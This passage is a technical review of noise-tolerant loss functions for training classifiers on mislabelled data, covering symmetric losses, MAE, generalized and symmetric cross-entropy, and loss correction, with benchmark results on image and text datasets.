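A convex loss can be symmetric only if it is a straight line, as van Rooyen and colleagues proved. If the losses for the two labels add up to a constant, each is the constant minus the other. Both are convex, so each must also be concave, and only a straight line is both convex and concave.

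The simplest such loss is 1 − z. Van Rooyen and colleagues call it the unhinged loss, because it is the hinge loss without the bend that keeps it from going below zero. The theorem of Long and Servedio does not apply to it because it has no lower limit. A confident score raises the loss a lot when the label is flipped, but lowers it by the same amount when the label is correct, and correct labels are more common. Because the loss has no lower limit, developers have to limit the size of the scores, or training would increase them forever.

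With such a limit, the best linear model's weights are proportional to the average of label times features, so it assigns a new example to the class it resembles more on average. In the dataset with γ = 0.05, the weights are in the ratio 1.15 to 0.15, and all four examples get positive scores. Flipping 30% of the labels multiplies both weights by 0.4, which changes no decision.

Van Rooyen and colleagues tested this on samples of 800 examples from a version of the same dataset. With 40% of the labels flipped, models trained with the hinge loss misclassified 42% of new examples on average, while models trained with the unhinged loss misclassified none. Models trained with the t-logistic loss, which is not convex, misclassified 22%, so giving up convexity is not enough to make a loss tolerant.

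A noise-tolerant loss can perform equally badly with and without noise. On one standard dataset, the model trained with the unhinged loss misclassified 19% of the test examples whether the training labels were clean or 20% of them were flipped. The model trained with the hinge loss misclassified 5% with clean labels and 21% with noisy ones. But comparing examples by average similarity can work well if the measure of similarity is good. In *An Average Classification Algorithm*, van Rooyen and colleagues used this method to tell handwritten threes from eights with 98.7% accuracy.

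A strong penalty on the squared size of the weights gives the ordinary convex losses some of the same tolerance. It keeps all scores close to zero, where any smooth loss is almost a straight line. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the hinge loss then has exactly the same solution as the unhinged loss, and that the solutions for smooth convex potentials approach it as the penalty grows.

### Is the loss or the model to blame?

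Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the negative result comes from the restriction to linear separators, not from the losses or the algorithms. Long and Servedio had already noted that the difficulty goes away if the model can be any function, since it can then classify every example correctly with the same low confidence. In the four-example dataset, a flexible model trained with cross-entropy would predict 0.7 for each example and get all four right. Mansour, Nock and Williamson also point to boosting algorithms (methods that combine many weak classifiers) that build branching programs instead of weighted sums and provably tolerate random flips.

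So the result is no reason to expect cross-entropy to fail in this way in a large neural network. It is more relevant when developers train only a final linear layer on fixed features. Such a reward model scores a pair of answers by a weighted sum of the differences between their features, with no constant term, which is the form of model Long and Servedio assume.

### Noise that depends on the example

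Raters usually make more mistakes on some examples than on others. Let ε(x) be the noise rate for example x. With two classes and a symmetric loss, the substitution in the proof still works for each example separately, and the noisy risk is the average of

(1 − 2ε(x)) × loss on the correct label,

plus a constant. Training on noisy labels is therefore like training on clean labels with some examples counting for less. If 5% of the labels for cooking questions are wrong and 40% of those for medical questions, a cooking question has a weight of 0.9 and a medical question 0.2. This does no harm if some model reaches a clean risk of zero, because that model has the lowest possible loss on every example, whatever the weights. If the model has to trade one group off against the other, it will give up accuracy on medicine.

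The damage has a limit. Let ρ be the lowest clean risk that any of the available models can reach, and let ε_max be the highest noise rate of any example. No weight is larger than 1, so the best model has a weighted risk of at most ρ, and the model that training selects cannot have a higher one. No weight is smaller than 1 − 2ε_max, so the clean risk of the selected model is at most ρ/(1 − 2ε_max). For K classes, with the wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes, Ghosh and colleagues give the bound as

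clean risk after training on noisy labels ≤ ρ / (1 − Kε_max/(K − 1)).

With two classes, ρ = 0.05 and ε_max = 0.3, this gives 0.05/0.4 = 0.125, so the risk can be up to 2.5 times as high as it could have been. At a maximum noise rate of 40%, it can be up to five times as high, and near 50% the bound is too large to be useful. The bound applies to the risk under the training loss, which equals the error rate only when that loss is the zero-one loss.

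The sigmoid loss never reaches zero, so its clean risk cannot be zero. In the two-class paper, Ghosh and colleagues prove that both it and the ramp loss still tolerate noise that varies between examples if some model classifies all the clean data correctly and β is large enough. The required size of β depends on the problem, and they suggest choosing it by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on data held back from training.

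All of these results require every example's noise rate to be below (K − 1)/K for K classes, which is one half for two classes. If raters always mislabel legal questions in a two-class task, ε(x) = 1 for those questions and their weight is −1. Minimizing a symmetric loss then pushes the model toward wrong answers about law as strongly as correct labels would have pushed it toward right ones.

### Noise that depends on the correct class

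Raters may also err more often on one class than on the other. In the earlier example, they pass 20% of incorrect answers but reject only 5% of correct ones. Under a symmetric loss, incorrect answers then have a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 and correct answers a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9. The unequal weights make no difference when the features show clearly whether an answer is right, but they can change the decision on doubtful answers. With clean labels, it is best to accept an answer if it has at least a 50% chance of being correct, but training on the raters' labels lowers this threshold to 40%. Cross-entropy has the same problem, since raters label an answer with a 40% chance of being correct as "correct" half of the time.

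Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that no useful loss keeps the same best solution under every combination of error rates. When the error rates are equal, the losses for the two possible labels must add up to a constant. When the rates are unequal, a weighted sum of those losses must be constant instead. Only a constant loss meets both conditions. Developers who know both error rates can correct for them by changing the weights.

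Changing the goal of training also helps. The balanced error is the average of the loss within each of the two classes, with both classes counting equally however many examples they have. Let α be the share of examples labelled positive that are really negative, and β′ the share of examples labelled negative that are really positive. For a symmetric loss, van Rooyen and colleagues prove that

noisy balanced error = (1 − α − β′) × clean balanced error + a constant,

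so the minimiser stays the same if α and β′ add up to less than 1, and developers need to know neither of them. However, the balanced error may not be what they want to minimise. If 95% of a chatbot's answers are correct, it gives the few incorrect ones as much weight as all the others together.

For class-dependent noise with more than two classes, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry's result requires that some model have a clean risk of zero, that the loss on any single label be at most C/(K − 1), and that the correct label be more likely than each wrong label. MAE satisfies the condition on the loss.

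### Asymmetric losses

If the correct label is always the most frequent one, a loss only has to favour that label. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a weaker condition than symmetry. Suppose the labels for an example appear with probabilities w₁ to w_K, and one of these is larger than all the others. A loss is asymmetric for these probabilities if a model minimises the expected loss by giving all its predicted probability to the most frequent label.

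MAE meets this condition for any such probabilities. For example, raters might label an answer "good" 40% of the time, "fair" 30% and "poor" 30%. The expected MAE is 2 minus twice the sum of the predicted probabilities, each weighted by how often its label appears. Moving probability from another label to "good" always lowers it, so the best prediction puts all the probability on "good". If "good" is the correct label, this prediction is right even though 60% of the labels are wrong. Zhou and colleagues prove that every symmetric loss is also asymmetric by their definition.

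The asymmetry ratio measures how well other losses do. Suppose a model moves a little probability from one label to another. This raises the loss on the first label and lowers it on the second. The asymmetry ratio is the smallest possible value of the decrease divided by the increase. A loss passes if its asymmetry ratio, multiplied by the frequency of the correct label and divided by the frequency of the most common wrong label, is at least 1.

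MAE has a ratio of 1. Cross-entropy has a ratio of 0, because the loss grows without limit as the probability given to a label that sometimes appears falls to zero. The exponential loss e^(−p/a), where p is the probability given to the label, has a ratio of e^(−1/a). With ten classes and 80% uniform noise, the correct label appears 20% of the time and each wrong label about 8.9%, so the correct label is 2.25 times as frequent as each wrong one. The exponential loss therefore tolerates this noise if a is at least 1.23. This loss is a curved, convex function of the probability, so knowing a limit on the noise allows a wider choice of losses than requiring full symmetry.

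With an asymmetric loss, the noise may depend on the class or the example, and developers don't need to know its exact rate. But the model must be flexible enough to give every example its own best prediction, and the correct label must be the most common one for every example. If labelers call one group of deer "horse" more often than "deer", the best solution under the loss is to classify those deer as horses.

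In experiments, the benefit depended on the type of noise. With 80% uniform noise on MNIST, one of Zhou and colleagues' losses, a modified unhinged loss, reached 96.7% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 with class-dependent noise, the same loss scored 84.9% at a noise rate of 30%, against 79.3% for cross-entropy. At 40%, it scored only 56.3%, against 74.7% for cross-entropy, and their two other new losses did about as badly. The theory still covered this case, because correct labels were more common than any one kind of wrong label. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to underfitting, meaning that the model failed to learn even the correct labels well.

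They also trained networks on photographs from 50 categories of WebVision, a collection of internet images with naturally occurring label errors. One of the asymmetric losses reached 69.4% accuracy, while the other losses and combinations they tried scored between 61.8% and 67.1%.

### Finite data and imperfect training

The theorems compare averages over unlimited data. For finite samples, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the error rate still approaches that of the best model as the sample grows, if the models are simple enough for the amount of data. Noise slows this down, multiplying the bound on the extra error from the finite sample by 1/(1 − Kε/(K − 1)), which is 2.5 for two classes at 30% noise. Such bounds typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so matching the noise-free bound takes about six times as much data.

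This result is of little use for a network large enough to memorise its training set. If 3 of 10 labels are wrong, the training loss under MAE is lowest, at zero, when the network reproduces all ten labels, including the wrong ones. Symmetry protects against errors on average over all possible random flips, but the network is trained on only one set of flips.

In practice, networks trained with MAE often do not memorise wrong labels, and Olmin and Lindsten investigated why. They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST after corrupting up to half of the labels. With cross-entropy, the networks memorised nearly all the labels within 500 passes over the data. With MAE and random starting weights, accuracy on clean test data stayed high. But when MAE training started from the weights of the networks that had already memorised the labels, the results looked much more like those for cross-entropy,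 and the training loss was lower than with random starting weights.

The networks that seemed robust had therefore stopped at a local minimum of their training loss, which happened to be a better solution than the global minimum. The theorem concerns the global minimum, so it cannot explain this result. Ghosh and colleagues had themselves warned that training with MAE is slow because its gradient can quickly become very small.

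### Tolerance and calibrated probabilities

A loss is strictly proper if its risk has a single minimum, at the true probabilities. Cross-entropy and the squared loss on predicted probabilities are both strictly proper. With noisy labels, the minimum is at the probabilities of the noisy labels instead, so the noise changes the best solution. Olmin and Lindsten prove that no strictly proper loss can have the same best solution with and without noise.

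Symmetric losses avoid the effect of noise by ignoring most of the information in the label probabilities. If a label is correct with true probability q and the model predicts p, the expected MAE is 2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p. This is linear in p, so its minimum is at p = 1 if q is above one half and at p = 0 if q is below. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry mistakenly state that the minimum is at the true probabilities. For q = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.84 at p = 0.7 but 0.60 at p = 1. Olmin and Lindsten show that symmetric losses in general do not guarantee calibrated predictions, even with unlimited clean data.

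When 70% of raters choose the longer of two answers, MAE leads to a prediction of 1, which is correct if the other 30% of the labels are slips. Cross-entropy leads to 0.7, which is correct if that 30% reflects real preferences. The labels look the same in both cases, so choosing between the losses means assuming one of these explanations.

For a flexible model with plenty of data, symmetric and non-symmetric losses lead to the same top choice, provided the correct label remains the most frequent. Olmin and Lindsten conclude that there is no theoretical reason to prefer a symmetric loss in that situation. The argument for a symmetric loss is stronger when the model is too simple to fit every group of examples separately, or when a chatbot samples its answers from the predicted probabilities.

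## Why do provably tolerant losses often learn badly, and which compromises help?

Mean absolute error (MAE) tolerates uniform noise in theory, but it can learn badly even when every label is correct. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained a network on correctly labeled photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With cross-entropy, the network reached a test accuracy of 39.92% after 7 passes over the data. With MAE, its best result in 2,000 passes was 38.29%. The symmetry theorem is about where the minimum of the risk lies, but whether gradient descent gets there in a reasonable time depends on the size of each example's gradient.

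### Gradient weights

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the label in the dataset, whether that label is right or wrong. It can be written as σ(z), where z is the score of the labelled class minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, point out that every loss that depends only on p pushes the model in the same direction, towards a higher z. Such losses differ only in how hard they push. By the chain rule, this gradient weight is the steepness of the loss as a function of p, multiplied by the slope of p as a function of z, which is p(1 − p):

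- Cross-entropy, −log p, has a steepness of 1/p, so its weight is 1 − p.
- MAE, which is 1 − p apart from a constant factor of 2, has a steepness of 1, so its weight is p(1 − p).

MAE therefore gives each example p times the weight it has under cross-entropy. If the model gives a wrong label a probability of 1%, that label has a weight of 0.0099 instead of 0.99. This protects the model from wrong labels. Statisticians call a loss with this property redescending. But a correct label on a picture the model has not yet learned to recognise can also have a p of 1%, and it gets the same tiny weight.

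The problem grows with the number of classes, because an untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly over them. With two classes, p starts near 0.5, and the weight is 0.25 under MAE and 0.5 under cross-entropy. With 1,000 classes, p starts near 0.001, and the weights are 0.001 and 0.999. Suppose an example's z rises at a speed equal to its weight. With two classes, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 1.3 times as long under MAE as under cross-entropy. With 1,000 classes, raising p from 0.001 to 0.9 takes 57 times as long, and 88% of the time under MAE passes before p reaches 0.01.

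Developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero during training, so a model that starts this slowly may never catch up. Ou and Zhang trained networks on clean labels with both losses. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, MAE reached a test accuracy of 91.9% and cross-entropy 93.0%. On CIFAR-100, MAE reached 9.9% and cross-entropy 71.0%. The MAE network was underfitting, as it had fitted only 10% of its training labels. On 400 classes of WebVision, the collection of internet images, MAE scored 0.25%, no better than guessing.

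MAE is equally steep for every p, so Zhang and Sabuncu had instead attributed the slow training to its treating all examples equally, without cross-entropy's emphasis on difficult ones. Ou and Zhang object that p hardly responds to the scores when p is close to 0 or 1. In effect, MAE favours examples of middling difficulty, and when there are many classes, almost no examples are like this at the start of training.

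### Generalized cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a family of losses between the two extremes:

loss = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

At q = 1, the loss is 1 − p, or MAE. As q approaches 0, p^q approaches 1 + q log p, so the loss approaches −log p, or cross-entropy. For a given q, the loss has steepness p^(q−1), and multiplying this by p(1 − p) gives a gradient weight of p^q(1 − p).

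| p | q = 0 (cross-entropy) | q = 0.7 | q = 1 (MAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.308 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The losses differ mainly on labels to which the model gives low probability. At p = 0.001, the gradient of generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7 is eight times as large as that of MAE, but less than a hundredth as large as that of cross-entropy. In the calculation with 1,000 classes, raising p to 0.9 takes 11 times as long with generalized cross-entropy as with cross-entropy, compared with 57 times as long with MAE.

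In return, the loss gives up exact symmetry. When raters flip 30% of the labels on correct answers, as in the earlier example, the risk is lowest where (p/(1 − p))^(1−q) = 0.7/0.3. For q = 0.7 this gives p = 0.94, compared with 0.7 for cross-entropy and 1 for MAE. Zhang and Sabuncu prove a limit on how much the noise can add to the clean risk, and this limit shrinks to zero as q approaches 1. For ten classes and q = 0.7, the loss is nearly symmetric, since its sum over all the labels stays between 11.4 and 12.9 whatever the model predicts.

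They also tried a truncated version, which is flat wherever p is below a threshold such as 0.5, so examples below the threshold have no influence. Since nearly all examples start below it, the researchers alternated between training on the kept examples and deciding again which ones to drop.

### Symmetric cross-entropy

Developers can add cross-entropy and MAE together instead of choosing a loss that lies between them. In *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) noticed that noise harms some classes much more than others. They flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random and trained a network with cross-entropy. The network recognised one class with over 90% accuracy and another with about 60%. Even on correctly labelled training pictures of the harder class, its average confidence was only about 0.5.

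To improve learning of the hard classes, they added reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the model's prediction and the label in the cross-entropy formula. The formula then takes the logarithm of the label's probability for each class, and that probability is zero for every class except the labelled one. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, they replaced it with a constant A, for example −4. Reverse cross-entropy then simplifies to −A(1 − p), which is MAE multiplied by a constant. The combined loss is α times cross-entropy plus β times reverse cross-entropy, and its gradient weight is (α − βAp)(1 − p).

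With their settings for CIFAR-10 (α = 0.1, β = 1, A = −4), the weight is about 0.10 at p = 0.001 and 1.05 at p = 0.5. An unlikely label keeps some influence, but only a tenth as much as a label the model is unsure about. For CIFAR-100 they chose α = 6 and β = 0.1. The weight is then (6 + 0.4p)(1 − p), almost exactly six times the cross-entropy weight, so little of the protection remains.

This may be why the gains on CIFAR-100 have not been reproduced. Wang and colleagues reported that symmetric cross-entropy reached 41% accuracy with 60% uniform noise, compared with 25% for ordinary cross-entropy. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) repeated the comparison and reported 22% for symmetric cross-entropy and 23% for ordinary cross-entropy.

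### Normalised losses and active–passive combinations

*Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that almost any loss can be made symmetric by dividing the loss for the given label by the sum of the losses for all the labels. The results for all labels then add up to 1 for every prediction.

Normalisation also lets a model lower the loss without making the label more likely, by increasing the sum the loss is divided by. Suppose there are three classes and the model gives the labelled one a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each. The normalised cross-entropy is 0.28. If the model changes the other two probabilities to 0.599 and 0.001, the loss falls to 0.11, although the label is no more likely and a different class now has the highest probability. Ou and Zhang show that the gradient of this loss starts large and then shrinks much faster than that of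 cross-entropy. On clean CIFAR-100, their network trained with normalised cross-entropy reached only 29.7% accuracy.

The 2020 paper addresses this by adding two tolerant losses, one active and one passive. *Active Negative Loss* (2024) explains that an active loss explicitly raises only the probability of the labelled class, while a passive loss also explicitly lowers the probabilities of the other classes. Normalised cross-entropy is active, and MAE and reverse cross-entropy are passive. A weighted sum of symmetric losses is also symmetric, so the combined loss keeps the tolerance guarantee.

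Ou and Zhang object that the distinction between active and passive losses depends on how the formula is written. MAE is active when written as 1 − p but passive when written as a sum of differences over all classes, although both versions give the same number. They suggest that the combination works because normalised cross-entropy has its strongest effect early in training and MAE has its strongest effect later. Together the two losses reached 68.3% on clean CIFAR-100, compared with 29.7% for normalised cross-entropy alone and 9.9% for MAE alone.

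### Robust losses as an implicit curriculum

A curriculum is a plan for which examples to emphasize at each stage of training. Ou and Zhang argue that a robust loss contains such a plan, because its gradient weights change with the model's predictions.

At first, correctly and wrongly labelled examples have similar values of z. The correct labels of a class pull the model in much the same direction, so their z rises faster. Under MAE, an example's weight grows as z rises, as long as p is below one half, which widens the gap. Learning from the correct labels also makes the model assign lower probability to the wrong ones, so they lose weight. Cross-entropy counteracts this because it gives the most weight to the examples with the lowest z.

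To test this account, Ou and Zhang divided the average weight of correctly labelled examples by that of wrongly labelled ones during training on CIFAR-10. With uniform noise, the ratio was between 3.2 and 3.6 for MAE, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for cross-entropy. With real human errors, it was 0.5 for cross-entropy but only 1.3 for MAE, so MAE's weights separated right from wrong labels much less clearly than under uniform noise. People tend to confuse things that look alike, so the model may also assign their wrong labels a fairly high probability. MAE still helped with human errors, as its accuracy was 10 points lower than with clean labels, while cross-entropy's was 29 points lower.

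### Repairing the start of training

If MAE fails because its gradient weights are too small at the start of training, developers can increase those initial weights. Ou and Zhang did this by stretching the curve of gradient weights so that a new network's examples no longer fall in the curve's flat tail. On CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, this raised MAE's accuracy from 1.3% to 60.6%. On 400 classes of WebVision, accuracy rose from 0.25% to 71.9%, slightly above cross-entropy's 70.2%, although they ran each WebVision experiment only once.

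Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, add a fixed number to the score of the labelled class instead. For example, adding 4.7 raises p from 0.001 to about 0.1, which increases the weight under MAE ninetyfold. They choose the settings from the number of classes alone, so they don't need to know the noise rate. With this change, several robust losses performed well on the full WebVision dataset, which has 1,000 classes and over a million images.

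Two papers from 2026 build new losses that avoid the slow start. In *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) subtract from a loss its average over all labels. The new loss always sums to zero over the labels, so it is symmetric. Applying this to cross-entropy gives the average score of all classes minus the score of the labelled class, which extends the unhinged loss to more than two classes. They prove that, under mild conditions, this extension is the only convex symmetric multi-class loss.

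Under the unhinged loss, every example has equal influence throughout training. Wrong labels keep their influence, but so do the more numerous correct ones, which lose most of theirs under cross-entropy once the model has learned them. Lemire Paquin and colleagues combine this loss with MAE in a loss they call α-MAE, multiplying the MAE part by the number of classes to cancel its tiny initial weight. They also rescale each set of scores to a fixed length because the unhinged loss has no lower limit. On clean CIFAR-100, α-MAE reached 74.0% accuracy, ordinary MAE 16.7% and cross-entropy 77.3%. With 40% uniform noise, α-MAE reached 65.9%, ordinary MAE 7.3% and cross-entropy 47.8%.

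Hu and Ma compare the labelled class with each other class in turn, dividing the label's probability by the sum of the two probabilities and applying a two-class loss to the result. In an untrained network this ratio is near one half, however many classes there are, so the initial gradient does not vanish. They prove that the resulting multi-class loss is symmetric exactly when the two-class loss is, given a suitable convention for pairs in which both probabilities are zero. They then add a term that rewards a high probability for the label and penalises high probabilities for other classes. One version of the combined loss is called the balanced quadratic function (BQF).

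### Artificial noise and human errors

Hu and Ma tested many of these losses under the same conditions. The table shows some of their results as percent test accuracy, averaged over three runs. The human errors come from CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which are versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that online workers relabelled. For CIFAR-10N, the table uses the "worst" set, which takes a wrong label if any of three workers gave one. In each human set, about 40% of the labels are wrong.

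| Loss | CIFAR-10: clean | 40% uniform | Human errors | CIFAR-100: clean | 40% uniform | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.4 | 58.1 | 61.8 | 71.4 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 89.3 | 82.3 | 75.3 | 64.6 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 91.3 | 79.4 | 73.7 | 70.6 | 38.8 | 48.5 |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 75.2 | 69.5 | 65.7 | 29.5 | 19.4 | 22.8 |
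| Normalised plus reverse cross-entropy | 91.0 | 85.9 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 58.1 | 55.1 |
| BQF | 91.6 | 87.6 | 81.8 | 71.5 | 64.6 | 59.8 |

Robust losses help less with human errors than with random ones at the same rate. On CIFAR-100, generalized cross-entropy gained 17 points over cross-entropy with uniform noise but only 2 with human errors. BQF gained 25 points with uniform noise and 10 with human errors. A 10-point gain is substantial for a change of loss, and BQF did no worse than cross-entropy on clean labels. Lemire Paquin and colleagues found that α-MAE was nearly as accurate as BQF on the two datasets with human errors, scoring 81.3% and 59.4%.

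The gains were smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures from shopping websites, labeled using the surrounding text. About 62% of these labels are correct, and some pairs of classes, such as knitwear and sweaters, are often confused. In Hu and Ma's experiments, cross-entropy reached 68.0% accuracy, generalized cross-entropy 69.1% and BQF 69.9%. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in 2019, with 68.8% for cross-entropy and 71.0% for symmetric cross-entropy.

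Many papers also report results with 80% of the labels flipped, where the results for different losses can differ greatly. Such rates are uncommon in practice, and Zhou and colleagues cite a survey that puts the noise rates of real datasets between 8% and 38.5%.

Results from different papers are hard to compare because other training choices also strongly affect accuracy. Three studies trained eight-layer networks with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise. Hu and Ma measured 58% accuracy, Lemire Paquin and colleagues 70%, and Wang and colleagues 79%. Different penalties on large weights and different learning rates probably explain much of this gap, which is as large as many of the reported gains from a new loss. On a 50-class subset of WebVision, generalized cross-entropy beat cross-entropy by 4 points in Hu and Ma's experiments but trailed it by 2 points in the results that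 Lemire Paquin and colleagues report.

### Overfitting late in training

Like cross-entropy, MAE and generalized cross-entropy give little weight to labels that the model has already learned, which favours the wrong labels late in training. Under MAE, a correct label that the model gives a probability of 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01, while a wrong label with a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 0.09.

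Ou and Zhang trained networks on handwritten digits for much longer than usual, at a constant learning rate. The networks trained with MAE eventually overfitted the wrong labels, as those trained with cross-entropy had. Olmin and Lindsten also found that networks can overfit wrong labels under MAE. More recent losses have the same weakness. Hu and Ma tracked accuracy on CIFAR-100 under five kinds of noise for networks trained with generalised cross-entropy, and with normalised cross-entropy combined with an asymmetric loss. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but under several kinds of noise it later levelled off or fell.

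The learning-rate schedule can therefore matter more than the choice between robust losses. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with 60% uniform noise under two schedules. When the learning rate declined smoothly to zero, five robust losses scored between 44.5% and 56.4%. When it stayed constant for 95% of training and then fell to a tenth of that value, they scored between 57.7% and 59.7%, so most of the differences between them disappeared. Cross-entropy improved too, but only from 29.0% to 35.6%.

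### When is early stopping enough?

If a network learns the correct labels before it memorises the wrong ones, a developer can keep cross-entropy and stop training in between. On handwritten digits with uniform noise, Ou and Zhang made cross-entropy robust just by raising or lowering the learning rate, and they expect early stopping to work for the same reason. Developers may have little reason to use a special loss on an easy task with random errors.

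Early stopping works less well when some classes take longer to learn than others, because no single stopping time suits them all. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the network was already losing accuracy on easy classes between passes 50 and 100, but it had still not learned the hard ones properly. They concluded that the failure to learn hard classes reduced accuracy more than overfitting did.

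A developer also needs to know when to stop training. With uniform noise, held-out examples with noisy labels are good enough for deciding this. Counting errors is itself a symmetric loss, so on average models rank in the same order on noisy labels as they would on clean ones. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the held-out labels contain the same mistakes, and the score can keep rising while the model learns to copy them.

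### Text labelled by language models

Most of this research uses images, and the results do not always carry over to text. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, studied models that mark names in a text and sort them into types, such as people, places or chemicals. They used several prompting methods to have two large language models label four datasets, then trained smaller models on those labels. The F1 score combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds.

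The small models largely reproduced the large models' errors. On the OntoNotes dataset, a small model trained on a language model's labels scored 65.5, close to the language model's own 66.2. When trained on clean labels, the small model scored 82.0.

Generalized cross-entropy made almost no difference. Its average F1 on the four datasets was 69.3, 73.3, 58.7 and 62.5, compared with 69.6, 73.7, 58.7 and 62.2 for cross-entropy. Three other losses from earlier work also stayed within a point of cross-entropy. Merdjanovska and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of errors. The language models missed some names, invented others, and gave some the wrong type or boundaries. Most words are not part of a name, so a missed name gets the most common label in the dataset, and a model's confidence behaves differently on words with that label than on names.

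They then tried leaving suspicious words out of the loss. A word counted as suspicious if the small model disagreed with its label and had a confidence below a threshold, which they estimated from the training data. Using a single threshold for all words lowered the score on the BC5CDR dataset from 69.6 to 64.4. Rules that targeted one type of error worked better, and the best rule for each dataset raised the score by 0.8 to 2.0 points. These gains are somewhat inflated because the best rules were chosen by their test scores. Using the rule for missed names on every dataset changed the scores by between −0.2 and +1.1 points.

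When Merdjanovska and colleagues used the correct labels to remove every mislabelled word from the loss, the small model did almost as well as with clean data. So the remaining labels were enough to learn from, and the hard part was finding the wrong ones. In 9 of 12 cases, the best rule targeted the most common type of error, but a developer needs a small set of clean labels to identify that type.

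## Can a loss be corrected when the error rate is known?

A symmetric loss can be used without knowing the error rate ε, but it does not produce calibrated probabilities and often trains slowly. Developers who know ε can instead keep cross-entropy and subtract what the wrong labels add to it on average. Natarajan and co-authors published this correction for two classes in 2013.

### Subtracting the effect of the flips

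The developer replaces the loss on the given label with

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the given label − ε × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why this works, let a be the loss on the correct label and b the loss on the wrong one:

1. With probability 1 − ε the given label is correct, and the corrected loss is [(1 − ε)a − εb]/(1 − 2ε).
2. With probability ε the rater has flipped it, and the corrected loss is [(1 − ε)b − εa]/(1 − 2ε).
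3. In the average, the terms with b cancel, which leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²]a/(1 − 2ε). The expression in square brackets equals 1 − 2ε, so the average is a, the clean loss.

At a noise rate of 30%, the weights are 1.75 and −0.75. Suppose an answer is correct and the model gives this a probability of 0.8, so the clean loss is 0.22. The corrected loss is −0.82 if the label is right and 2.65 if it is flipped. Its average is 0.7 × (−0.82) + 0.3 × 2.65 = 0.22, which equals the clean loss. The corrected loss can be negative even if the original loss never is, as *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out.

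The average matches the clean loss at every prediction, so the best prediction is the same. In the earlier example, 90% of people prefer answer A, but after random flips only 66% of the labels favor it. Minimizing cross-entropy gives a prediction of 0.66, minimizing MAE gives 1, and minimizing corrected cross-entropy gives 0.9. For a symmetric loss, b is a constant minus a, so the correction only rescales and shifts the loss, which is why symmetric losses work without ε.

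The correction also handles unequal error rates, which symmetric losses do not. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives the formula for two different rates. Suppose raters mark 20% of incorrect answers as correct and 5% of correct answers as incorrect. For a label of "correct", the loss for that label gets a weight of 1.07 and the loss for the opposite label gets −0.07. For a label of "incorrect", the weights are 1.27 and −0.27. The correction raises the threshold for accepting an answer from 40% back to 50%.

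### Backward and forward correction

With more than two classes, the developer also needs to know how often each class is given each wrong label. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes this with a matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i gets the label j.

Backward correction lists the model's loss for every possible label and multiplies the list by the inverse of T. The two-class formula is a special case. The method works with any loss, and the corrected loss, averaged over the noisy labels, equals the clean loss for every prediction.

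Forward correction changes the model's predictions by multiplying its probabilities for the correct classes by T. This gives a predicted probability for each noisy label, which the loss compares with the label in the dataset. If the model gives "correct" a probability of p and raters flip 30% of labels, the predicted share of "correct" labels is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p). When every answer is correct, 70% of the labels are "correct", so the prediction fits exactly at p = 1. The guarantee is weaker than for backward correction because only the minimum is the same as with clean labels. It also requires a flexible model and a loss, such as cross-entropy, whose minimum lies at the true probabilities.

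Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, backward correction gives more weight to labels the model rates as unlikely, and forward correction gives them less. If the noise rate is 30% and the model gives a label a probability of 1%, the gradient weight is 0.99 under ordinary cross-entropy, 1.74 under backward correction and 0.013 under forward correction. Forward correction therefore resembles MAE in largely ignoring labels to which a trained model gives a low probability, but it avoids MAE's slow start. With 100 classes and 40% uniform noise, an example's weight in an untrained network is about 0.59 under forward correction and 0.01 under MAE.

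Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on image datasets and IMDB film reviews. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they switched 60% of the labels in half the classes to a similar class, such as "deer" to "horse". For CIFAR-100, they did this in every class. For the reviews, they flipped 40% of the labels for one sentiment and 5% for the other. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The CIFAR results come from single runs.

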